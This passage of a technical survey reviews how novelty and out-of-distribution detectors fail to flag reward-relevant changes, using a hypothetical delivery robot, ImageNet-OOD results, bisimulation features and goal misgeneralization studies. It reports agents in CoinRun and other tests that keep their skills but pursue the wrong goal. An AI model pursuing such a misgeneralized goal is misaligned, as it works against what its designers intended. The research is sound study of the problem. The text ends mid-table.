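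p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det J(x)|

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and its determinant is the factor by which f expands volume around x.

Suppose, for example, that the ground temperatures a heat sensor measured in training followed a Gaussian with a mean of 25 °C and a standard deviation of 10 °C. The density is then about 0.040 per degree at 25 °C and 0.00044 per degree at 55 °C, so the hotter ground looks about ninety times less likely. Now suppose the sensor saturates, so its output changes by one unit per degree around 25 °C but by only 0.005 units per degree around 55 °C. Measured per unit of output, the density at 55 °C is 0.00044 / 0.005, or about 0.089, which is more than twice the density at 25 °C. Each temperature still has its own output, so no information is lost, yet the dangerously hot ground now looks more ordinary than ground at 25 °C. Switching from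 Celsius to Fahrenheit would not cause this reversal, because it stretches every part of the scale equally.

Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can make the density the same everywhere, so that no point looks more novel than any other. Their first proposition shows that a designer could give every point almost any density by changing a single coordinate. Requiring the features to follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not solve the problem. Their second proposition shows that, with two or more features, there is always an invertible change that leaves the overall distribution exactly as it was but swaps the densities of a chosen ordinary point and a chosen outlier.

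They also construct a picture in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are close to black. The near-black pixels are spread over a range of colors a thousand times as large as the range of the white ones, so both groups have about the same density. A perfect density model therefore flags a rare dark gray and neither of these groups, though a person would notice the white pixels at once.

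These are mostly existence proofs, and cameras aren't designed to fool novelty detectors. Le Lan and Dinh concede this, but point out that manufacturers tune sensors for other purposes, and that resizing and other processing change images in ways nobody chose with novelty in mind. Pixels are therefore one choice of coordinates among many, not a neutral starting point.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that likelihood is the best possible detector if novel data are spread uniformly. But data spread uniformly in one set of coordinates are usually not uniform in another. Le Lan and Dinh prefer to make the assumption explicit by dividing the training density by a background density that describes where novelties are expected. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which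 cancels. Ren and colleagues' method is one version of this. For the robot, a designer could pick a background in which brightness varies as it did in training and heat varies much more widely. If brightness and heat are independent, brightness then cancels and the ratio is unusually low for hot ground. To pick this background, the designer would again have to suspect that heat might matter.

The other response is to measure the likelihood of something other than pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found that a modern diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave house numbers the higher likelihood. The same approach separated the two sets well when they applied it to the internal features of an image classifier, but the results depended heavily on the choice of features. With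 ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as the training data, they tried encoders that had learned from images without labels. Averaged over four sets of novel images, the AUROC was 0.932 with features from the DINOv2 encoder and 0.638 with features from the MAE encoder. On photographs of plants and animals, the MAE features gave 0.414, worse than chance.

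## Semantic and covariate shift as a model of harmful and harmless change

Detectors that work on raw observations flag black cars as readily as invisible ones because they cannot treat some changes as unimportant. The distinction between semantic and covariate shift, from image classification, seems to offer what they lack. A classifier trained on cats and dogs should flag an airplane as unfamiliar (a semantic shift) but still recognize a cat in dim light (only a covariate shift).

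Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define both shifts formally. Let x be an image and y its correct label, and let P_tr and P_te be the distributions in training and in testing:

Covariate shift: P_te(x) ≠ P_tr(x), but P_te(y | x) = P_tr(y | x)

Semantic shift: Y_te ∩ Y_tr = ∅, so P_tr(y) = 0 for every label y in Y_te

Here Y_tr and Y_te are the sets of labels that occur in training and testing. Under covariate shift, the test images differ from the training images, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. Under semantic shift, none of the test labels occur in training.

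*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as separate axes, so an image can move along either or both. It describes an image by its attributes, such as its texture or the shape of a bird's beak. Semantic attributes determine the label, and covariate attributes can vary without changing it.

If "label" is replaced with "intended reward", this distinction seems to be what the delivery robot needs. Greenness and heat become semantic attributes and brightness becomes a covariate attribute, so a robot that stops only when it detects semantic shift would stop for hot ground and keep going at dusk. The designer could also use existing methods for detecting new classes. But these methods only help if they respond more to new classes than to new appearances, and if intended rewards are enough like labels.

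### Detectors respond to style more than to new classes

Many older tests take their new classes from a different collection of photographs, so the test images differ from the training images in style as well as class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built a test set that keeps differences other than class small. Many image classifiers train on 1,000 of the about 21,000 classes in the full ImageNet. The new classes came from the rest, which were collected in the same way.

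They removed every class above or below a training class in ImageNet's hierarchy. Ice cream is a training class, for example, so they removed frozen dessert. They also removed all living things, which are placed inconsistently in the hierarchy, and classes that people confuse in photographs, such as violas and violins. After 20 hours of choosing classes by hand and a 6-hour final check, they had 31,807 images from 637 classes.

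They tested nine detectors on 13 network architectures. The simplest uses the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label, and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. Max-Logit uses the network's largest raw output, before conversion to probabilities, and Energy combines all the raw outputs. Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal features, and ViM combines features with outputs. The table gives the AUROC for five of the nine detectors, with images of new classes as positives and images of familiar classes as negatives.

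| Detector | Familiar classes in ordinary photographs | Familiar classes in artistic renditions | Familiar classes in sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Max-Logit | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.378 | 0.307 |

All nine detectors scored below 0.5 on both the renditions and the sketches, so they usually gave a sketch of a familiar thing a higher novelty score than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. The simplest detector did best. Newer detectors had seemed better on an earlier test set with photographs from another source. ASH-B, one of them, beat the maximum softmax probability by 5.5 points on that set but was 0.3 points behind it on ImageNet-OOD.

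Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested whether detectors respond more to cartoons and paintings than to new classes only because those images are further from the training photographs. They measured each image's distance to the nearest training image, using the features of a separate network trained without labels. At similar distances, Energy, ViM and a detector called ReAct still responded more to changed style than to new classes. This comparison isn't conclusive on its own, because the distances depend on that network's features.

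They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier remained 98% confident of the right label. Before the zoom, Energy, ViM and ReAct each rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD; afterwards, the figures were 84%, 62% and 61% respectively. This is a single picture, but a test on networks with random weights gave a similar result. These networks have learned nothing, so the detectors should not rate any image as more familiar than another. They did perform near chance on new classes, but they confidently flagged blurred photographs and rated noisy ones as unusually familiar. Some of the sensitivity to style evidently exists before training.

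### Tests that count changed style as familiar

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) changed the test so that detectors lose points for flagging covariate shift. Its benchmarks count familiar classes as familiar even when they appear in a new style. In one benchmark, the classifier is trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. House numbers and digits from another handwriting collection count as familiar, and letters count as novel.

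Without the restyled digits, the maximum softmax probability separated letters from digits with an AUROC of 0.888, and Energy did so with 0.997. Including the restyled digits lowered the scores to 0.325 and 0.255. In a medical version, the familiar data included chest X-rays from other hospitals, and the novel images included CT scans. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.113, so it nearly always scored the other hospitals' X-rays and the familiar ones as more novel than the scans.

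Yang, Zhou and Liu propose a score called SEM, which tries to cancel style:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here x stands for features from the network's last layers, which mix content and style. xₙ stands for the averages and spreads of the first layer's features, which mostly reflect style. A low score means unfamiliar content. The subtraction resembles Ren and colleagues' correction for backgrounds and assumes that content and style are independent. SEM scored 0.967 on the letters and 0.995 on the CT scans. It did much worse on some images that were unlike the training data in every way, scoring only 0.525 on CIFAR-10 photographs when the training data was chest X-rays.

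In the original test, which had no restyled digits, the style term alone scored 0.998 on the letters, so a detector can do almost perfectly on that test without measuring content. For a robot, SEM might also cancel a change that matters. In a thermal camera's image, uniformly hot ground mainly raises the average pixel value, which SEM would probably treat as style.

Newer detectors have the same weakness, though recent tests show it less strongly. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine detectors built on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Adding covariate shift lowered every detector's AUROC by 3.7 to 7.3 points, and the best fell from 0.810 to 0.751. The test restyles the new classes as well as the familiar ones, so style misleads the detectors less than in the digit benchmark. On satellite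 photographs, where the covariate shift was the year of the image and the new classes were unfamiliar types of building or land use, all nine scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Recent papers still use full-spectrum tests, including *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and, with a different set of restyled images, *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

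This is difficult partly because a single score discards the information about what changed. If the delivery robot's detector reports a squared distance of 9, the cause may be 3 units of heat or 3 units of brightness. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, unless the score almost always determines the input exactly, there are two different kinds of shifted data that produce the same distribution of scores as the training data.

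They also tested whether scores could identify the kind of change. They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on five kinds of novel data, including flipped photographs, partly blacked-out photographs and butterflies. Mahalanobis distance detected novelty with an average AUROC of 0.84, but a small network given that distance identified the kind of data correctly only 50% of the time. Their own method, DISC, records many measurements while a diffusion model removes noise from the image, and it reached 71%. Combining the scores of all the older detectors did as well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the combination reached only 34%, compared with 62% for DISC. The network that identified the kind of data was trained on labeled examples of each shift, which a designer doesn't have for a feature nobody thought of.

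### Should a detector look for new classes or for mistakes?

Many researchers disagree with the full-spectrum test's assumption that covariate shift deserves no alarm. Wang, Vaze and Han describe a car whose vision system learned to recognize cars in daylight. The system needs one detector for bicycles, a new category, and another for night scenes, where the categories are familiar but the system probably makes more mistakes. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also argues that detectors should catch covariate shift, because it can make a network's outputs unreliable. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) treats damaged images as worth flagging even though their labels stay the same.

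The disagreement comes from two different goals. In new-class detection, the positives are images whose class was absent from training, while in failure detection they are any images the classifier gets wrong. If the training data included ostriches, a blurred ostrich that the classifier calls a goose is a positive only for failure detection, and one that it gets right is a negative for both.

Improving new-class detection can worsen failure detection. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared ordinary photographs with their new classes, Max-Logit beat the maximum softmax probability by 0.7 points at new-class detection but lost to it by 2.8 points at failure detection. Both detectors ranked the new classes almost identically. Max-Logit gained its small lead by rating misclassified photographs of familiar classes as more familiar, although a warning system should flag those photographs.

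The definition of a reward-relevant shift covers a change in the intended reward and a failure of the designed reward to track it. The second part is much closer to failure detection. Experimenters can score failure detection on images because they have the correct labels, but nobody has a record of intended rewards to check the designed reward against.

Flagging a shift can also conflict with coping with it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that engineers design image networks to give the same answer when lighting or position changes, so it makes little sense to use those answers to detect the change. They trained one network to be uncertain about a set of outside images, a method called outlier exposure. Its accuracy on covariate-shifted images of familiar classes was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training.

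### Putting the intended reward in place of the label

The formal definitions can fail to separate harmful from harmless change when the intended reward, r, replaces y. Suppose r is a fixed function of the robot's sensor readings, x. Then P(r | x) is the same everywhere, and every change in the readings is a covariate shift. Hot ground therefore falls into the same supposedly harmless category as dusk.

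Hot ground is not a semantic shift either, because a semantic shift requires values of r that never occurred in training. If crossing hot ground is worth −5, the same as crossing a lawn in training, the value is not new. A parcel worth twice as much as any in training would be a semantic shift, even if the designed reward handled it perfectly.

Wang, Vaze and Han also give a different formal definition of semantic shift, in which P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. This fits a robot with no heat sensor, which gets identical readings from cool and hot asphalt even though their intended rewards differ. If the readings keep the same distribution, no detector that uses only those readings can detect the shift at a rate higher than its false-alarm rate.

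The version with attributes still works after the substitution, since it depends only on whether the features that matter have changed. But it assumes that someone has already sorted the attributes by whether they matter. An experimenter can look up whether "airplane" is among a classifier's labels, but the intended reward has no such list, and a designer who tried to write one would miss exactly the omitted features.

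One could try to avoid the list by giving the detector examples of "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, unseen class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, but did poorly on animals such as hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Wang, Vaze and Han found a similar limit with outlier exposure. It raised the average AUROC from 0.944 to 0.986 on small test sets, where the extra training images resembled the novel ones, but lowered it from about 0.84 to 0.81 on larger new-class tests, where the extra images did not resemble the novel ones. Pictures of lava might help the robot with other molten or burning ground, but there's little reason to expect them to help with lettuce.

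### The boundary depends on the task

Even a complete list of labels doesn't always settle whether an input belongs to a new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky consider a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. It may have learned to tell dogs from vehicles or animals from vehicles, since the training data fit both. Depending on which it learned, a cat is either a new class or a familiar class with a new appearance. To avoid this ambiguity in ImageNet-OOD, they assigned each training class the broadest category that still separated it from the others, and excluded everything in those categories. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) concludes that realistic applications involve semantic shift "for a specified context".

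The robot's designed reward has the same ambiguity. A penalty on greenness is consistent with both "stay off lawns" and "stay off plants". A bed of lettuce is a new kind of thing under the first reading and an unusually green example of a familiar kind under the second. Both readings fit the lawns and paths in training, so the training data can't determine which one the designer meant. The makers of an image benchmark can decide such cases by defining the labels, but for the robot the answer depends on what the designer wants.

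### New objects that don't matter and familiar ones that do

A new kind of object may be irrelevant to reward. *SEVI* (2026) describes tests on a robot that plugs in USB connectors, with unfamiliar objects and different cables placed in the scene. The task and the definition of safety stayed the same, but the average Mahalanobis distance in the features of the robot's safety model rose from about 1.2 to more than 8.5.

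Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, compared the effects of adding harmless and confusing objects to a scene. A simulated robot arm had to put colored blocks into bowls. The harmless objects, such as a honey dipper, looked nothing like the blocks or bowls, while the confusing ones, such as a spatula with a square purple head, resembled them. A detector based on reconstruction error flagged 24% of the trials with a harmless object and 51% of those with a confusing one. A language model given a description of the scene flagged 16% and 86%, respectively. Even the harmless objects made the arm fail more often, so an object with no effect on the intended reward can still be a reason to doubt the policy.

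Elhafsi and colleagues use "semantic anomaly" in a third sense, for familiar things in a misleading combination. Their examples come from Tesla cars that reacted to traffic lights carried on a truck and to stop signs pictured on billboards. The traffic lights are real, so they belong to a known class, and they look much as they always do. In simulation, such scenes made a car stop in dangerous places, including on a freeway. A Mahalanobis detector caught 47% of the trucks and 31% of the billboards. A language model caught 84% and 94%, but raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary observations. This kind of harm comes from how the objects relate to each other, which neither axis of the two-axis scheme obviously covers.

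Covariate shift can also be harmful. Dusk was harmless in the delivery robot's example because the greenness reading stayed accurate. If the robot gets greenness from a camera that loses color in the dark, a lawn may register as a bare path, and the robot will drive across it without a penalty, even though the intended reward for doing so hasn't changed. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a drone's vision system was trained on daytime images and consistently performs worse at night. A detector that had learned to ignore all lighting would do well on a full-spectrum test but miss this failure. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) avoids a fixed rule about lighting by raising an alarm only when the robot's performance drops, but performance measured by the designed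 reward leaves out whatever that reward leaves out.

### What "semantic" means for agents

Unlike a classifier, an agent can create novelty by acting. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* mentions a drone that relies on learned models of how others will react. If the drone starts to fly very aggressively, it creates situations where those models are dangerously inaccurate. An agent that only changes where it goes causes a covariate shift under the formal definition, since P(x) changes but P(r | x) need not. The recommendation website that drives diversity to zero would then also cause a covariate shift.

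Papers on reinforcement learning also use "semantic" in a different sense. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the usual definitions do not carry over because an agent's data have no labels. They call an anomaly sensory if it changes the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics, as a smudged lens does, and semantic if it changes the dynamics, as stronger gravity does. *DEEDEE* (2025) keeps this usage, with wind as another example. The distinction matters for benchmarks because an experimenter can add noise to observations that are already recorded, but has to change the dynamics while the agent is running. Otherwise, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the recorded states will no longer match the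 agent's actions.

Changes in dynamics tend to do more harm than sensory changes. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) reports larger drops in performance from changes such as wind and gravity than from faulty sensors, although the experimenters chose the size of each change and avoided any that made the agent fail at once. But the CartPole agent that assumed the wrong gravity balanced its pole as well as before, so a semantic anomaly in this sense can be harmless. Hot ground is neither a sensory nor a semantic anomaly, because the robot's sensors read it correctly and its wheels turn as usual, at least until the battery fails.

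## Novelty measured in features learned for the task

A detector won't flag new wallpaper if wallpaper doesn't affect the features it measures. The agent may already have such features, because a network that has learned a task turns every observation into internal features, and training tends to keep those that help with the task and discard the rest. The Atari detector described earlier used such features from the second-to-last layer of the policy network. Nobody has to list what matters, because the labels, rewards or actions in the training data determine it. But the rewards in the training data are designed rewards, so training can also discard features that the designer left out of the reward.

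### How training loses information

Suppose a simple model predicts the delivery robot's designed reward from greenness, g, and heat, h. The designed reward is −g, and the prediction is a·g + b·h, where training adjusts the weights a and b. In training, the two features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the average squared error is

(1 + a)² + b²

The error is smallest when a is −1 and b is 0. Any weight on heat makes the predictions worse, so training removes it. Training would remove any weight on brightness for the same reason, so the calculation doesn't distinguish a feature the designer forgot from one the designer was right to leave out.

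Deep networks, however, lose information gradually from layer to layer, and their early layers usually retain much more than the output needs. The novelty a detector can detect therefore depends on which layer it uses.

The data-processing inequality limits what a detector can do after such a loss. Let P be the distribution of inputs in training, Q the distribution in deployment, and φ any function that turns an input into features. If φ(P) and φ(Q) are the resulting distributions of features, then

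KL[φ(Q) ‖ φ(P)] ≤ KL[Q ‖ P]

No function of the input can separate two distributions better than the input itself. For detectors, this is because every rule about an image's features is also a rule about the image. For example, "sound an alarm when the third feature exceeds 5" picks out a specific set of images. The best detector on images is therefore at least as good as the best detector on features.

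When heat is 3 standard deviations higher on hot ground than on ordinary ground, the KL divergence between the two is 3²/2, or 4.5. Any representation that keeps heat intact preserves this divergence. It falls to 0 in a representation that contains only greenness, and no score, threshold or further network applied to it can raise the divergence again.

The inequality applies to the best possible detector, and building that detector requires knowing what will change. Raw observations could therefore do badly in the earlier experiments without contradicting it. A designer who knew that hot ground was coming could monitor heat alone and set the threshold at 2.33 units. That detector would catch 75% of hot-ground readings with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones, however many other features the robot recorded. Mahalanobis distance, which treats every direction alike, caught only 5% in the earlier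 example with 100 irrelevant features. A designer who doesn't know what to expect can therefore improve detection a lot by discarding features, as long as they keep the one that matters.

### Bisimulation

Bisimulation gives a precise definition of what a task requires a representation to keep. Two states s₁ and s₂ are bisimilar if, for every action a and every group G of bisimilar states,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a)

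where R is the reward and P(G | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s into G. The definition refers to itself, because the groups it mentions are the ones it defines. In effect, two states belong together if no sequence of actions could ever produce different rewards from them.

Exact equality is too strict in practice, since the slightest difference in reward would separate two states. A bisimulation metric instead measures how far apart they are:

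d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [(1 − c)·|R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c·W(s₁, s₂, a)]

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability, with d itself measuring how far each piece moves. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

A path at dusk is at distance 0 from the same path at noon if dusk changes neither the robot's rewards nor its movements. A lawn is at a nonzero distance from the path because the designed reward penalizes greenness. Hot ground is at distance 0 from cool ground if the heat damage never affects the designed reward, for example because the battery only ages faster and the owner pays for a new one.

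If the battery fails during the run and the robot stops earning, heat does predict future reward. The metric then gives hot and cool ground different positions, but the distance between them shrinks quickly as the failure is delayed. Suppose c is 0.9, the outcomes are certain, and the failure reduces reward by 1 unit on every later step. The distance is then 0.9ᵏ, where k is the number of steps before the failure, which is 0.35 for a delay of 10 steps and 0.005 for a delay of 50. A single step on grass that loses 1 unit of reward gives a distance of 0.1, so the metric puts the lawn about twenty times as far away as the ground that destroys the battery 50 steps later.

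Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder (a network that turns observations into features) to reproduce a metric of this kind. They drew pairs of states from the agent's experience and adjusted the encoder to minimize

(‖z₁ − z₂‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γW)²

where z₁ and z₂ are the features of the two states, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, and γ discounts the future. W is now the distance between a learned model's predictions of the features that come next. Training moves two states apart if their rewards differ or if they lead to different futures, and otherwise moves them together.

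The encoder learns from what happened in training, which creates two further gaps. No ground in training was hot enough to kill a battery, so the encoder had no such failures to learn from, even if heat would affect future reward in deployment. The encoder also learns from the agent's own actions, so it can give the same features to two states that would differ only under actions the agent never tries.

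Zhang and colleagues' method worked as intended for control. They trained agents to control simulated bodies from images whose backgrounds were plain, moving colored circles or natural videos. A method that learns by reconstructing the image generally did best with plain backgrounds, but the bisimulation features did substantially better than the alternatives with natural videos. An encoder trained with the circles also worked with the videos, so it could ignore backgrounds it had never seen.

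They then tried the method in a driving simulator, where the reward increased with progress along a highway and decreased with steering and the force of collisions. Cars with bisimulation features drove 179 m on average, compared with 123 m for an agent that learned directly from pixels and 107 m for a related method called DeepMDP, though DeepMDP's crashes were milder. In a plot of the learned features, obstacles on the right side of the car lay close together whether they were dark walls, bright cars or trucks. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because the kind of obstacle is irrelevant to the task. The reward for a collision depends only on its force, though most people would also care whether the car was about to hit a wall or an occupied truck.

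Zhang and colleagues' guarantees also cover only the designed reward. If the encoder merges states within a distance ε of each other, the best achievable total of discounted designed reward changes by at most 2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)). The intended reward has no such bound, since it can differ by any amount between two states at distance 0. They also prove that the features contain everything that causally influences the designed reward, so the features will work for any other reward that depends on the same influences. Features learned for walking worked for standing and running. Zhang and colleagues expect them to fail for picking up objects, because a reward for walking does not train the encoder to represent the objects.

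The intended reward is another such reward. If it depends on heat and the designed reward doesn't, a detector that uses the robot's bisimulation features has the same problem as the walker that has to pick things up. Researchers still build such features on purpose. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), for example, adds a bisimulation objective to a recent type of world model to suppress visual features irrelevant to the task.

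### Missing information and information that is hard to find

A detector can fail because its features lack the information that separates new inputs from old, or because they mix that information with so much else that the detector can't pick it out. Li and colleagues measured both problems in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet.

To measure what information the networks' features were missing, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of labelled familiar and novel images. A real detector has no such labels, because nobody has examples of the novelty in advance. Even with them, the classifier could not fully separate familiar images from the harder sets of novel ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any detector based on those features. That is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one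 misses, but no classifier could recover information the features have lost altogether.

They then measured how much irrelevant features hurt detection. They found the main directions of variation in the familiar and novel features combined, and kept the number that gave Mahalanobis distance its best result. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. In the two transformer networks, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier. A designer can't simply reuse those directions, because which ones help depends on the kind of novelty. The 32 directions that helped one network recognize new classes from ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting unfamiliar textures, plants and animals.

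Describing the familiar features more accurately doesn't help either. Li and colleagues started with the covariance estimated from a network's training features and gradually replaced it with the identity matrix, which ignores all correlations. The fit to the training data got worse, but detection steadily improved. Larger networks retained more information, but even a very large version of DINOv2, trained on images from across the internet, had more than 5% error from missing information on ImageNet-OOD.

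In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, such as fur or legs, probably separate dogs from them too, and the training task didn't require any features that distinguish dogs from cats. Scores based on the network's output probabilities have the same limit, because the network computes its outputs from these features.

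Dogs would have been easy to detect if the network had learned to tell cats from foxes. Similarly, a designer who wants features to keep an omitted quantity could train them on a harder or broader task, but would have to hope that the task happens to involve that quantity.

### Feature collapse and distance-preserving training

Feature collapse is the mapping of visibly different inputs onto the same internal features, as happened to the cats and dogs. One remedy is to train the network so that distances between inputs survive in the features:

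m·‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ ≤ M·‖x₁ − x₂‖

The lower limit, m, prevents collapse, and the upper limit, M, prevents a tiny change in the input from producing a huge change in the features. Training can impose both limits on a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If training keeps the change in g(x) below a fraction q of the change in x, the layer multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − q and 1 + q.

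This guarantee weakens with depth. With q at 0.5, ten layers can shrink some distances to a thousandth of their original size and stretch others 58-fold. The guarantee also fails at any layer that outputs fewer numbers than it receives, because such a layer can't preserve every distance.

A more basic drawback of distance preservation for detecting reward-relevant novelty is that it preserves distances between raw inputs. In the earlier camera example, dusk added five times as much to the squared distance from an ordinary image as a broken bottle did, so it is √5, or about 2.24, times as far away. If M is less than 2.24 times m, dusk also stays further away than the bottle in the features, whatever the network has learned. The network can rank the bottle above dusk only if the designer lets it shrink some changes much more than others, and then it can also shrink the changes that matter.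 Distance-preserving training helps with dogs whose learned features resemble those of cats, but it brings back the false alarms over lighting.

Some training methods instead deliberately pack each class more tightly. CenterLoss, for example, adds a penalty for the distance between an image's features and the average features of its class. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested its effect on a detector that combines Mahalanobis distance with two other scores and was trained with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The detector's average AUROC on house numbers, other photographs and random noise was 0.9366 with CenterLoss and 0.9483 without it, although classification accuracy was slightly higher with CenterLoss. Ray suggests that tight clusters distort the covariance matrix and leave less room to separate novel images.

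This is weak evidence that collapse does harm. The comparison used one random seed. Over five seeds, the version with CenterLoss averaged 0.9337 with a standard deviation of 0.0085, and its best run reached 0.9448, so chance could explain much of the difference. The text and the table are also inconsistent on some of the other results. Ray cites earlier work in which a technique that hastens collapse improved detection. In another of Ray's comparisons, features from a middle layer and the last layer together gave 0.9366, compared with 0.9270 for the last layer alone. This supports the idea that early layers retain useful information, but the difference is just as small and also comes from one seed.

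### Goal misgeneralization

A network can even lose a feature that the designed reward includes, if another feature predicted the reward equally well in training. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that the reward depends on feature u and that a second feature v always equaled u in training. The prediction a·u + b·v then equals (a + b)·u on the training data, so any split of the correct total weight between u and v fits that data perfectly, including one that puts no weight on u.

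*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrates the consequences in CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against the end wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran and jumped skillfully but often passed the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

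They call this goal misgeneralization: in a new environment, the agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. This differs from a badly designed reward, because in CoinRun the designed and intended rewards are the same, and the agent scores badly on both. In another of their tests, an agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red line instead, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it followed color more than shape.

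Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition to any learning system and require that the system could have achieved the intended goal. One of their agents learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalized repeatedly. The agent could observe these penalties, which never occurred in training when it followed its partner, so its observations contained evidence that something had changed. They also gave a language model ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown variables each, in which it had to ask for the missing values. When then given a problem with no unknowns, 6 + 2, the model asked, "What's 6?"

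More varied training reduces the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead investigates training that minimizes the agent's worst-case regret. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether designers can predict an agent's behavior in new environments from how they trained it, using more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 new environments for each.

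Varied levels help in CoinRun because the reward depends on the coin, so an agent that ignores a misplaced coin loses reward. Training the delivery robot on hot ground would not have this effect. If the designed reward is the same on hot and cool ground and the battery survives until the end of training, the robot can cross any amount of hot ground without learning to represent heat.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

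Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used CoinRun to test whether a detector would flag the misplaced coin. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right and another, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins, and the expert chose the action for each step that the detector flagged. They ran each experiment on 1,000 random levels and compared the methods at equal rates of expert help, because more help leads to more coins.

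Five of the detectors used the agent's probabilities for its next action, on the idea that an agent in an unfamiliar situation should be unsure what to do. Their measures of uncertainty, such as the highest probability or the entropy (the overall spread), performed about equally well, and the agent did better with any of them than without help. However, it mostly asked for help once it had reached the wall at the far right, where the coin should have been, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of the level.

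Two more detectors used Deep SVDD, which trains its own network to pack the training data into the smallest possible sphere and scores new inputs by their distance from the center. One received the raw image and the other received the agent's latent features, taken from the second-to-last layer of its policy network. The raw-image detector was barely better than those based on actions. Trinh and colleagues suggest this is because the coin covers too few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. The latent-feature detector did clearly better than both the raw-image and action-based detectors.

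None of these methods clearly beat asking for help at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step did much better than the action-based detectors and about as well as the observation-based ones. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the expert can steer the agent toward the coin before the agent runs past it. The detector on latent features also asked throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin, so its good result doesn't show that it detected the relevant change.

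To find out how much better a detector could be, they used reinforcement learning to train two helpers to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. Unlike the detectors, the helpers trained on levels with misplaced coins. Both did far better than every other method and better than the expert playing alone. The table shows how often each asked for help.

| What the helper received | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
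|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's latent features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

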